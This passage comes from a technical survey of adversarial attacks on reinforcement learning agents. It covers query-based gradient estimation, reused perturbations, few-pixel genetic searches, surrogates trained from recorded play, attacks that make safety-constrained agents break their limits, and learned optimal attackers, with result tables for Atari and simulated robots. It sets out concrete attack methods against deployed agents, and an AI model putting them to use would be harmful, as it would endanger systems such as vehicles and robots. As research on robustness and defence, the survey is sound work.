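4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, starting from the new neighbours, for a set number of rounds. Treat the gradient as zero wherever the search never went.

Xiao and colleagues proved that this method finds large gradients more efficiently than random sampling if those gradients cluster at all. For example, if 10% of pixels have a gradient above the threshold, the method is more efficient as long as the neighbours of those pixels are above the threshold more than 10% of the time.

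They also bounded the total error of the estimate. Each value with a large gradient contributes at most a constant times $\delta^2$, which the attacker can shrink by taking smaller steps. Each remaining value contributes at most $\theta$, because the attacker may have treated its gradient as zero. The bound is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the search found every large gradient, which sampling can't guarantee, and because thousands of neglected small gradients can add up to more than the large ones. The proof also assumes a smooth function, but common networks have kinks.

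### One perturbation for many frames

Even several thousand queries per frame add up to millions over a game that lasts thousands of frames. Consecutive frames look alike, so a perturbation that works on one may work on the next. Xiao and colleagues therefore averaged the estimated gradient over the first $k$ frames, computed a single perturbation from the average, and added it to every later frame.

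To save more queries, they used only the 20% of those frames in which the Q-values of the actions varied most. With $k=60$, that leaves 12 frames at about 5,900 queries each, or roughly 71,000 queries in total. By their count, a full estimate on each of 500 frames would take 7 million queries in total.

Xiao and colleagues offer a proof that perturbing a frame with more varied Q-values reduces the return more. The proof relies on extra assumptions, and under its own algebra, discounting can reverse the order when the frame with more varied Q-values comes later. It also addresses only which frame to perturb, not which frame yields a perturbation that works elsewhere. The support for selecting frames this way therefore comes from the experiments.

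### Training an imitation of the agent

The 2019 version contains another query attack, which the 2022 version leaves out. The attacker collects observations, records the target's Q-values $\mathbf q^T$ for each and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. The surrogate's own Q-values are $\mathbf q^S$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf q_i^T}{\tau}\right)\cdot\ln\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf q_i^T/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf q_i^S)} .$$

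This is zero when the surrogate gives every action the same probability as the target does. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much probability goes to the target's highest-valued action. With the Pong Q-values from the FGSM example, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "down" from 0.50 to 0.98. After training the surrogate, the attacker runs FGSM on it and passes the perturbation to the target.

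The imitation is trained on the target's own outputs and needs no rewards, unlike the surrogate in an ordinary transfer attack. The attacker makes all the queries before the attack.

### Results in five environments

Xiao and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Pong, the Atari racing game Enduro and the driving simulator TORCS, and DDPG agents controlling Hopper and the running robot HalfCheetah. On a scale from 0 to 1, the L-infinity budgets were 0.005 and 0.01, except in TORCS, where they were ten times larger, at 0.05 and 0.1. The smallest budget is just over one grey level of an 8-bit image.

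The table shows the returns. The last column gives the returns under a reused perturbation, computed by adaptive sampling with 100 rounds on 12 of the first 60 frames.

| Environment | Budget | No attack | White-box FGSM | Transfer FGSM | Finite differences on every frame | Reused perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| TORCS | 0.1 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 28.2 |
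| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257.1 | 3,447.6 | 2,149.7 | 6,173.8 | 8,263.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257.1 | 980.1 | 1,021.5 | 1,273.6 | 1,498.4 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061.4 | 1,703.0 | 1,736.8 | 1,731.2 | 1,843.5 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061.4 | 1,687.2 | 1,694.4 | 1,711.3 | 1,718.8 |

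The figures for the two robots probably cover full episodes of 1,000 steps, although Xiao and colleagues describe all of these as returns over the first 500 frames. The robots' clean returns equal the full-episode returns in their appendix, and one attacked HalfCheetah agent scored just as much.

Finite differences reduced the agent's score about as much as white-box FGSM in almost every case. In TORCS at the smaller budget, the access gap was 6.1 points out of 571.4. It was 1 point in Pong, zero in Enduro and less than 1% of the clean return in Hopper. Transfer also came close to white-box FGSM in most cases, but in TORCS at the smaller budget the agent still scored 45.2 points. In Pong, doubling the budget changed none of the scores, which suggests that the attacks had already done nearly all the harm possible in 500 frames. Smaller budgets might have shown a larger gap.

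HalfCheetah at the smaller budget is the exception. Finite differences caused a relative loss of 25%, white-box FGSM 58% and transfer 74%. The attack using a surrogate therefore did more harm than the one using the real network, although Xiao and colleagues suggest treating white-box attacks as an upper bound on attack performance. Finite differences should estimate the gradient almost exactly for an input of only 17 values, so lack of access to the weights probably doesn't explain their poor result. The finite-difference and white-box attacks may have used different loss functions, since the white-box attack follows Huang and colleagues, who lowered the probability of the preferred action instead of aiming for the worst one.

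Chance may also have played a part, and gaps of a few points are too small to interpret. The tables don't list the number of episodes or the spread of the returns, and every score in Pong and Enduro is a whole number, as we would expect if each came from a single game. In TORCS, replacing the computed perturbation with random noise gave returns of 582 to 604, up to 6% above the clean return.

In TORCS, the imitation attack lowered the agent's returns more than the transfer attack did, whether or not the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Xiao and colleagues plotted the returns but did not give the numbers, so the attack's access gap cannot be calculated exactly.

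### How many queries a useful estimate needs

For TORCS, Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of sampling rounds. The query counts below are averages per image at a budget of 0.05; the counts at 0.1 are nearly the same. The last row gives the full finite-difference estimate for comparison.

| Rounds | Queries per image | Return, new perturbation each frame (0.05 / 0.1) | Return, reused perturbation (0.05 / 0.1) |
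|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,233 ± 50 | 220.6 / 22.3 | 492.2 / 433.2 |
| 20 | 2,042 ± 77 | 89.8 / 23.6 | 483.0 / 391.2 |
| 40 | 3,513 ± 107 | 43.2 / 18.9 | 334.4 / 136.7 |
| 100 | 5,926 ± 715 | not reported | 28.7 / 28.2 |
| Full estimate | 14,112 | 11.9 / 14.9 | 30.3 / 22.6 |

At the larger budget, the attack did nearly as much harm with ten rounds as with the full estimate, using an eleventh of the queries. At the smaller budget, it took 40 rounds to match the transfer attack, which uses no queries. A rough gradient seems to be enough when the attacker can make large changes.

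Reusing a perturbation required a better estimate. At the smaller budget, the agent kept more than half its return with 40 rounds but lost 95% of it with 100. The choice of frames also mattered. With full estimates at that budget, a perturbation from the 12 frames with the most varied Q-values cut the return to 30.3, while one from the 12 with the least varied Q-values left it at 302.5. When only the first ten frames were available, even the best two produced a weak attack, with a return of 400.8, but averaging over all ten cut the return to 9.4.

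Reuse failed in some of the other environments. At a budget of 0.005, it lowered the agent's score in Enduro only from 43 to 27 and did not lower it in HalfCheetah. The attack falls short partly because the agent plays undisturbed during the opening frames while the attacker gathers its estimates.

### Changing a few pixels without a gradient

An attacker who only wants to change the agent's next action does not need the whole gradient. *Minimalistic Attacks* used a genetic algorithm in which each candidate solution lists the positions of one to ten pixels and how to change each one. The algorithm starts with ten candidates, queries the agent's action probabilities for each, keeps the best two, and combines and randomly alters candidates to produce the next set.

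The search scores each candidate by subtracting the probability of the action the agent originally preferred from the highest probability among the other actions. It stops when the score becomes positive, which means the agent's choice has changed, or after 400 evaluations. That limit is less than 1% of the queries needed to estimate a full gradient for an Atari input.

This attacker, like that of Lin and colleagues, perturbs only frames in which the agent strongly prefers one action, but it measures the preference by the entropy of the action probabilities. The experiments covered six Atari games and four training algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR), with 30 runs for each setting.

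In most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to ruin the agent's play. In Breakout, all four policies lost more than half their return when the attacker changed one pixel per attacked frame. The DQN agent fell from 224 points to 13.7, a loss of 94%, although the attacker perturbed an average of six frames out of 535. The PPO agent lost much of its reward after 27 attacked frames. In Qbert, with four pixels and a loose entropy threshold, the PPO agent dropped from 14,000 points to 2,000.

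In Space Invaders, the A2C agent scored higher than the DQN agent without an attack but lost its reward faster as the attacker changed more pixels. DQN agents seemed to resist attacks better in Pong and Seaquest at most entropy thresholds, but this may only reflect how the attacker chose which frames to perturb. Probabilities derived from Q-values are spread differently, so fewer DQN frames met a given threshold.

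The experiments include no white-box attack under the same limits, so they don't measure how much the attacker would have gained from reading the weights. The losses also aren't comparable with those in Pong and Enduro above, because the genetic algorithm can turn a black pixel white, which an L-infinity budget of 0.01 doesn't allow.

### Querying an agent while it runs

If an agent acts ten times a second, the attacker has a tenth of a second to compute each perturbation. Estimating the full gradient for an Atari agent in that time would require a query every 1.8 microseconds. Xiao and colleagues rate finite differences as too slow for real time and adaptive sampling as slow, but they do not report running times. Finite-difference queries don't depend on one another, so an attacker with enough hardware could process them in large batches. Adaptive sampling needs fewer queries, but each round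 depends on the results of the previous one. The same is true of each generation in a genetic algorithm.

The attacker also needs a second copy of the agent that answers without acting, because a running agent acts on each observation it receives. A car that received 14,112 test images would make 14,112 driving decisions. If the copy runs on the attacker's own computer, the weights are stored there too, and an attacker who can extract them has white-box access. If the copy is an online service, the provider can limit the number of queries and look for long runs of nearly identical images.

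The more practical query attacks stop querying the agent once they have trained an imitation of it or, if they reuse a perturbation, after the opening frames. Xiao and colleagues used the reuse method to design a printed patch that would make a small Anki Vector robot choose a bad action, such as driving into a wall. Placed directly in front of the robot, the patch worked at 50% of the viewing angles, compared with 55% for a patch designed with white-box access. In four other positions, the rates were 29–38% for the reuse patch and 33–48% for the white-box patch. These figures measure how often the attacks succeeded, not how much reward the robot lost.

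*Minimalistic Attacks* also made the search much faster by starting it with the perturbation that had worked on the previously attacked frame. In some cases, that perturbation worked again with no further search. This test used only four frames from each game.

Some agents also act slowly enough for an attacker to make thousands of queries. *Minimalistic Attacks* gives the example of systems that recommend treatment for sepsis or HIV, where time may pass between recording a patient's data and acting on it. The attacker would still need both a way to alter the data and a copy of the agent that returns its action probabilities.

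## Attackers that can only watch the agent

A company can block query attacks by not giving out copies of its agent, but it often can't stop people from watching the agent work. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images by radio to a server, where the agent picks an action and sends it back on a separate channel. If the company encrypts only the action channel, an attacker may be able to intercept and alter the images without seeing the actions.

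Two experiments from 2019 and one from 2026 test how much harm an attacker can do with recordings of the target agent. In all three, the attacker can change the agent's observation at every step but can't read the agent's weights or try out perturbations on it beforehand.

### What each overheard signal makes possible

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Their attacker can't play the game, so it can't train an ordinary surrogate policy. Instead, it records the signals it observes while the target plays, trains a substitute model on them and uses that model for a transfer attack.

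| Signals overheard | Substitute model | Harm compared with a surrogate policy trained in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Predicts the next frame | Generally less, but about the same in Breakout |
| Frames and rewards | Predicts the discounted sum of future rewards | Generally needs a larger budget to do the same harm |
| Frames and actions | Predicts the target's action | About the same in all four games |
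| Frames, actions and rewards | Any of these, plus a forecast of which moments matter | Less when both attack only at chosen moments |

The action predictor resembles the imitation model that Xiao and colleagues fitted to queried Q-values, but it learns only from actions the target took during play. The frame predictor doesn't need the actions because it can infer them from consecutive frames. If the paddle in Breakout is further left in the next frame, the agent moved left. Little else in Breakout is hard to predict, which probably explains why the frame predictor did so well there. In Pong it must also predict the opponent's paddle, and in Seaquest the passing fish, neither of which the agent controls.

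Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the reward predictor did worse because rewards are rare and variable, which makes their future sum hard to estimate. The way they computed the perturbation may also have contributed. A model that outputs a number has no preferred action to treat as correct, so they used its own output plus a small constant $c$ as the label. If $V(x)$ is the predicted sum and the observation is $x_0$, the loss and its gradient at $x_0$ are

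$$J=\tfrac12\big(V(x)-V(x_0)-c\big)^2,\qquad \nabla_x J=-c\,\nabla_x V(x_0).$$

When $c$ is positive, a perturbation that raises the loss lowers the substitute's predicted sum of rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the target will choose a worse action.

The researchers averaged returns over ten episodes at each of five budgets. They plotted the results and described the differences in words, so the study shows which attacks did more harm but not the relative losses. It also has no white-box attack. Its "upper bound" is a surrogate policy from an attacker who can use the environment but not the target's weights. The comparison therefore measures what the attacker loses by being unable to play the game rather than by being unable to read the network.

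An attacker may have to watch the agent for days. To train each substitute model, Inkawhich and colleagues filled a buffer with 100,000 recorded steps, trained on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this with new steps until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, they filled the buffer about 53 times and used over five million steps. At 15 decisions per second, a common rate for Atari agents, recording that many steps would take about four days of continuous play.

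An attacker who can observe all three signals can also choose when to attack. For every possible action, one model predicts the next frame and another estimates the future rewards from that frame. The attacker perturbs the observation only if these estimates differ widely between actions. This did markedly more harm than attacking at random times, but less than applying the method of Lin and colleagues to a surrogate policy. The surrogate had learned by trial and error which actions matter, while the two models were trained on the behavior of only one policy.

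Taking many small steps, with momentum to steady their direction, worked no better than a single step was expected to, and the results were often disappointing. Inkawhich and colleagues think the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute model. A white-box attacker doesn't have this problem because it computes the perturbation on the target model itself.

### Predicting actions from 500 recorded episodes

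Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker 500 recorded episodes and no access to the training environment. They trained a sequence-to-sequence model, a kind of network best known from machine translation, to predict the target's actions. The model takes in the target's recent observations and actions, along with the current observation, and outputs either the next action or the next ten.

The researchers tested the model on Pong, Cartpole (where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart) and Space Invaders. For DQN agents, it predicted the next action with 97% accuracy in Pong, 93% in Cartpole and 86% in Space Invaders. When it predicted ten actions, its accuracy was 97%, 83% and 82%, respectively. The six figures average about 90%.

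The attacker then used the model to compute FGSM and PGD perturbations and added them to the target's current observation. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also added Gaussian noise, which requires no model. In Pong, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail, while in Space Invaders the norm had to be at least 4.0 to affect the agent. A frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values, so these norms correspond to typical changes of about 0.010 and 0.048 per pixel, or roughly 2 and 12 grey levels in an 8-bit image.

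In Cartpole, FGSM and PGD changed the target's action more often than noise of the same L2 norm did, whether the target was trained with DQN, A2C or Rainbow (an extension of DQN). But in all three games, these gradient attacks reduced the return by about as much as noise did.

### Why more changed actions did not cost more reward

The linear approximation explains why gradient attacks change more actions. With $n$ input values and weights of similar size, FGSM moves the output about $\sqrt n$ times as far as noise of the same L2 norm. That factor is 2 for the four readings in Cartpole and 84 for an Atari frame. Even an inaccurate substitute model should therefore beat noise on Atari. If the signs of its gradient agree with the target's for just 51% of the pixels, the attack keeps 2% of its full effect, which is 1.7 times the effect of noise.

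The similar returns in Pong and Space Invaders thus need another explanation. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks became weaker as an episode went on, and they suspect that the target drifted into states missing from the training data of the attacker's model. A good Pong agent keeps its paddle near the ball, so the recordings contain few frames with the two far apart. After several wrong moves, the paddle may be at the bottom of the screen while the ball is at the top. The target may still be able to recover, but the attacker's model was trained on few examples of what the target does in such a position, so the model's gradient there may be useless. The same problem is known in imitation learning, where small errors lead the learner into unfamiliar states and it then makes larger ones.

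The attacker also doesn't know which wrong action would do the most harm. FGSM and PGD only pushed the target away from its preferred action, and many other actions don't reduce its reward. Recordings of a competent agent seldom show what happens after a bad move.

Two features of the experiment may have added to the effect. The model's input includes the target's past actions, so in a game where the agent often repeats a move, it could predict the next action well while making little use of the current frame. Its gradient with respect to that frame would then be a poor guide to the target's gradient. The returns also varied widely over the 20 runs for each setting, partly because an attack does more harm if it begins when the agent is close to danger. With that much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage over noise.

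In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also tested a "time-bomb" attack, in which the attacker perturbed a single frame to change an action several steps later. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the attack worked on A2C agents more often than on Rainbow agents, although the attacker's model had learned from a DQN agent. The test also showed that actions and rewards are only loosely connected, because sending the agent down a different path often did little harm to its score.

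### The random-noise baseline

Zhao and colleagues also argued that earlier published attacks did only slightly better than random noise, and that researchers should have used noise as a baseline. This baseline is important in any comparison of access levels because noise requires no knowledge of the agent. If noise does as much harm as an attack of the same size, the loss shows that the agent is fragile but not that the attacker's information was useful. Two attacks that do no better than noise will have an access gap near zero, whatever the attackers know.

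The criticism is too broad if it covers white-box attacks, which Zhao and colleagues did not run. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) had already compared white-box FGSM with noise on every frame and found FGSM "orders of magnitude more effective". *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives figures for A2C agents. The last column shows the range over seven gradient attacks.

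| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Gradient attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 47 to 437 |
| Pong | 0.008 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 to −20.8 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 80 to 183 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 to 586 |

Noise caused almost no loss in three of the games. In Space Invaders, it caused a relative loss of 28%, compared with 87% for the strongest attack. Without the noise baseline, a study would have credited the attacker with damage that required no information.

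However, full access doesn't guarantee that an attack beats noise. Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent controlling Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with a budget of 0.05. Noise lowered its return from 4,620 to 4,480. An attack that pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its usual value lowered it to 4,469. Another attack, which trains its own estimate of future rewards and chooses perturbations that lead to low-valued actions, lowered it to 914. On Hopper, with a budget of 0.075, the same two attacks left returns of 1,505 and 779, compared with 2,915 under noise and 3,168 without an attack. An attack may therefore fail to beat noise because its objective is poorly chosen, even if the agent isn't robust.

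The target's training matters too. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, all the methods performed similarly and a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.8 ruined the Pong agent, so noise of about that size must have done serious harm. If the budgets in the table are L-infinity limits, as is usual for FGSM, the A2C agent in Pong withstood noise nearly as large without losing a point. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that even small uniform noise significantly lowered the scores of agents trained only on clean frames, so they trained all their targets with added noise before attacking them. Their substitutes still reduced the return of these hardened agents, which is good evidence that attacks built from recordings can do more harm than noise.

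A fair baseline must also match the attack in size. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has the same L-infinity limit, but its L2 norm is only about 58% as large. Moving each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random makes the L2 norms match.

### Agents with a safety limit

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used recordings to attack agents that must obey a safety rule, such as a speed limit. Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its return while keeping its cost, the total penalty for breaking the rule, below a limit.

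The attacker has 100 recorded episodes of the target's observations, actions and rewards. Unlike the attackers of 2019, it can also use the environment, though it doesn't know the safety rule or the formula for the reward. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate policy to earn at least as much reward as the target without exceeding the target's cost, as measured by a constraint model.
2. Train the constraint model to assign a high cost to the surrogate's behaviour and a low cost to the target's. If the surrogate earns reward in a way that the target avoids, the model learns to treat that behaviour as forbidden. The attacker alternates between these two steps.
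3. Train a third model on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
4. At each step of the attack, use the gradients of all three models to find a perturbation that makes the surrogate choose an action with a high predicted cost. Add this perturbation to the target's observation.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and a rolling ball. The table gives the average reward without an attack and the approximate loss at the largest L-infinity budget, which was 0.1 for Ant and 0.2 for the ball.

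| Task | Target's return | Target's cost | Surrogate's return | Surrogate's cost | Target's cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 1,398 | 23.6 | 1,342 | 22.7 | over 65 |
| Ant with a forbidden area | 2,066 | 77.9 | 2,068 | 61.4 | about 500 |
| Ball running forward | 1,369 | 146.0 | 5,019 | 240.5 | about 180 |
| Ball circling | 92 | 0.0 | 534 | 118.0 | about 70 |

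Fan and colleagues report that the target's return stayed at a comparable level. The attack thus made the agents less safe without reducing their return much, so the experiment provides little evidence about how access to the model affects the loss of return.

The attack raised Ant's cost more than four attacks that use the target's gradients did. With the forbidden area, none of those four pushed the cost above 150. Two of them, FGSM and PGD, are designed to make the agent perform badly, not break the rule. A third maximises the cost predicted by a network from the target's own training. This is the right objective, but the network's predictions may be poor in unsafe states that the trained agent rarely visits.

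The evidence is weaker than the largest increases suggest. For Ant with a speed limit, the target's average cost without an attack was 23.6, already above the limit of 20. In the two ball tasks, the surrogate earned about four and six times the target's return, so it imitated the target poorly. Fan and colleagues also tried their learned constraint model in the attack that maximises predicted cost. For Ant with the speed limit, this attack produced a cost of 23 to 25, about the same as without an attack, and it did no better with the true safety rule.

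### Why reward and safety can part

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why an agent may lose no reward when an attack makes it unsafe. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points on the best route that keeps to the pavement and 130 on a shortcut through traffic. Safe training teaches it the first route. An attacker who alters its observations so that it takes the shortcut raises its return by 30%, a relative loss of −30%.

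Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the safety limit, because otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. An attacker that raises the return of an optimal safe agent therefore always makes the agent unsafe. Liu and colleagues used this result to design an attack that maximises the target's reward. A company that monitors only the reward wouldn't notice anything wrong.

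If tempting policies exist and the class of possible policies is wide enough, the best safe policy provably has an expected cost exactly at the limit. An agent following this policy has no safety margin, so any attack that raises its expected cost puts it over the limit.

In Fan and colleagues' results for the circling task, an attack that used the true safety rule with a budget of 0.3 raised the ball's safety cost from 0 to 8.1, but also raised its return from 92 to 414. An attack can also lower reward without making the agent less safe. If an attacker tricks a car into standing still in an empty car park, the car loses all its reward for making progress but doesn't hit anything.

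Both papers offer upper limits on the harm. The proof by Fan and colleagues assumes that the perturbation hardly affects the cost of the agent's action, although changing the action is the only way it can do harm. Liu and colleagues allow for this change. If an attacker perturbs one observation by at most $\epsilon$, the expected discounted cost of an optimal safe policy rises by no more than

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

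Here $L$ limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $p_s$ is the highest probability that any one action leads directly to an unsafe state, and $C_m$ is the largest cost of a single step. An attacker can do less damage to an agent that reacts smoothly to its observations and stays far from unsafe states.

### What refusing queries keeps from an attacker

Recordings and queries both give an attacker pairs of observations and actions, but only queries let the attacker choose the observations. In the experiment by Inkawhich and colleagues, an attacker with only recordings still did serious harm, and its action predictor did about as much damage as a surrogate trained in the game. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, an attacker with recordings did little more damage than noise. Several differences between the attacks could explain these different results.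 Inkawhich and colleagues used a model that takes only frames as input, perturbed the whole stack of four frames, and attacked agents hardened against noise.

Refusing queries is therefore not a reliable protection. How much it helps is unknown, because neither study ran a white-box attack on the same targets. The attack by Fan and colleagues needed no queries either, but it also used the environment, so it is a poor test of what an attacker can do with recordings alone.

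Hiding the agent's actions may help more than hiding its rewards, since the action predictor generally did more harm than the reward predictor. But hiding actions won't help much if the next image reveals them, as in Breakout. Agents that learned from demonstrations may also be vulnerable, because an attacker with similar demonstrations could train a surrogate in the same way. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacks transferred between such agents reduced task success by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on three robot tasks.

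A company also can't fully block queries from an attacker who alters observations and sees the resulting actions, because each altered observation is in effect a query that the agent answers with its next action. The attacker gets only one query per step, and each may change the course of the episode. But the attacker could record the answers and retrain its model on them, including answers from the unfamiliar states where the model of Zhao and colleagues seems to have failed.

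## Learning an attack from reward alone

The attackers in the previous section knew which actions the agent usually took, but not which wrong action would reduce its reward the most. An attacker that can see the agent's rewards can find this out by trial and error. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) trained attackers this way on small control tasks and Pong. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did so on simulated robots. These attackers don't need the agent's weights or gradients.

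### The attacker's decision problem

The 2020 model of Zhang and colleagues treats the fixed target policy as part of the attacker's environment and each perturbation $\delta$ as an action. The attacker's expected reward and transition rule in a true state $s$ are

$$\bar r(s,\delta)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,r(s,a),\qquad \bar p(s'\mid s,\delta)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the agent's expected reward for action $a$. If a perturbation in Pong makes the agent move up with probability 0.8 and stay still with probability 0.2, the attacker's reward and next state mix the results of those two moves in the same proportions.

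The value of a perturbation to the attacker, assuming it attacks as well as possible from then on, satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,\delta)=\bar r(s,\delta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,\delta)\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\epsilon}Q^*(s',\delta').$$

This is the worst-case equation from the first section with its sign reversed and a separate value for each perturbation. This form suits learning because, after a step in which the agent earned $r$ and reached $s'$, the attacker can move its estimate of $Q^*(s,\delta)$ towards $-r+\gamma\max_{\delta'}Q^*(s',\delta')$. The attacker doesn't need to know the transition rule or the policy's formula, because the observed step already reflects both.

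The equation also applies to agents without gradients. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which the agent's policy is a table of actions, one for each square. The agent earns 1 at its target and −1 at each trap, and the attacker can change the agent's observed position to a neighbouring square. The best attack repeatedly sends the agent into a trap, so its total reward falls without limit. The weakness is in the policy, which treats every observation as correct, and a smoother neural network wouldn't fix it.

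### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for ten steps, so its clean return is 10. The attacker can trick it into either of two wrong actions. "Slow" earns 0.5 and the episode continues, while "exit" earns 0.9 and ends the episode. "Slow" is just across the nearest decision boundary, so a gradient attack that only pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it choose "slow" at every step, which reduces its return to 5.

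Let $W_k$ be the lowest return the attacker can force with $k$ steps left. With no discounting and $W_0=0$,

$$W_k=\min\{\,1+W_{k-1},\;0.5+W_{k-1},\;0.9\,\},$$

where the three terms stand for leaving the agent alone, slow and exit.

| Steps left | Leave alone | Slow | Exit | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 (slow) |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 (exit) |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 (exit) |
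| 4 to 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 (exit) |

The best attack therefore makes the agent exit at once, leaving it with a total reward of 0.9. An attacker that minimised only the next reward would make the agent choose slow every time, because 0.5 is less than 0.9. Exiting does more harm because the agent loses the rewards of the remaining nine steps.

The attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which aims for the action with the lowest Q-value, would also choose exit here, because at the first step exit has a Q-value of 0.9 and slow has one of 9.5. But these Q-values assume that nobody disturbs the agent afterwards, so they are misleading when the damage takes several wrong moves in a row. Suppose instead that the agent walks along a ledge. It can stumble, which earns 0.7, or step sideways to the edge, which earns 0.9. From the edge, an undisturbed agent steps back and loses nothing more, but a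 second sideways step earns 0 and ends the episode. At the start, stumbling has a Q-value of 9.7 and stepping sideways has one of 9.9, so the attack makes the agent stumble ten times and leaves a return of 7, whereas two sideways steps would have left 0.9.

Russo and Proutiere argue that an attacker minimising the return must use the values of the policy while it is under attack, and that attacks based on the undisturbed policy only approximate the best one. They compared three attacks on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent loses a point per step until it reaches one of two corners. The attacker could shift the observed position by one square. Their best attack, which plans several steps ahead, kept the agent from ever reaching either corner from 27 of the 34 starting squares. Aiming for the lowest-valued action did so from 26, and making the preferred action less likely did so from only 10. The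 last attack thus fell short mostly because it ignored the values of the other actions, while planning ahead added only one square on this simple grid.

### Training the attacker without gradients

The attacker of Zhang and colleagues is a neural network that takes in the true state and outputs a perturbation. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Observe the true state $s$ and draw a perturbation $\delta$ from the attacker's network.
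2. Cut $\delta$ down to the budget, add it to the state, and pass the result to the target policy.
3. Let the target act, and record its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Store $(s,\delta,-r,s')$. After a batch of such steps, change the network so that perturbations with good results for the attacker become more probable.

An attacker can learn without seeing the agent's actions, because the stored data do not include them. It must still see the true states and the rewards, and control the agent's observations throughout training.

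In step 4, the attacker uses PPO, the algorithm that also trained its targets. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, gives the basic formula behind such an update:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal J(\phi)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}_\phi(\delta_t\mid o_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the weights of the attacker's network, $o_t$ is the observation before the attack, and $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better than usual a perturbation turned out for the attacker. The only gradient in the formula is that of the attacker's own network. *CIVA* labels this procedure PA-AD, but the original PA-AD also uses the target's gradients, so readers should check which version a comparison tested.

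Russo and Proutiere instead trained their attacker with DDPG. They ruled out a DQN because it would need one output for every possible perturbation, whereas DDPG's actor network outputs a single perturbation for each state. A critic network learns from the rewards to estimate $Q(s,\delta)$, and DDPG uses the critic's gradient to adjust the actor.

Their actor ends in a fixed layer that shortens any perturbation longer than the budget. For example, with an L2 budget of 0.05, the layer turns (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.10, into (0.03, 0.04). They changed the limit in this layer to produce attacks for other budgets without retraining, although an attacker trained at one budget may not be the best at another. Later comparisons of attacks list the method as OPTIMAL. The name describes the objective, since a neural network trained for a limited time may not find the best attack.

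They also describe a version for an attacker that can read the policy. If the agent is deterministic, the value of a perturbation depends only on the action it leads to, so the critic can learn the values of actions instead of perturbed observations. This is a much smaller problem in a game with large images and few possible moves. However, the attacker needs the policy's gradient to work out how to change the observation.

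### Small control tasks and Pong

Russo and Proutiere ran tests on four control tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A second version lets the agent choose any force instead of picking from a list. The other two are LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, and Cartpole. The agents were trained with DQN, DRQN (a DQN with memory) or DDPG, and all scored within 5% of a reference score for good play. For the gradient attack, they chose the one by Pattanaik and colleagues, which had done more harm in their tests than the one by Huang, Papernot and colleagues.

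The table gives the average loss at a perturbation budget of 0.05, as a percentage of the unperturbed reward. The last column averages over three policies, though the attacker trained against only one of them.

| Task | Agent | Gradient attack | Learned attacker, policy it practised on | Learned attacker, three policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | 14.5 | 49.9 | 28.5 |
| MountainCar | DRQN | 8.2 | 16.8 | one policy only |
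| Cartpole | DQN | 6.3 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
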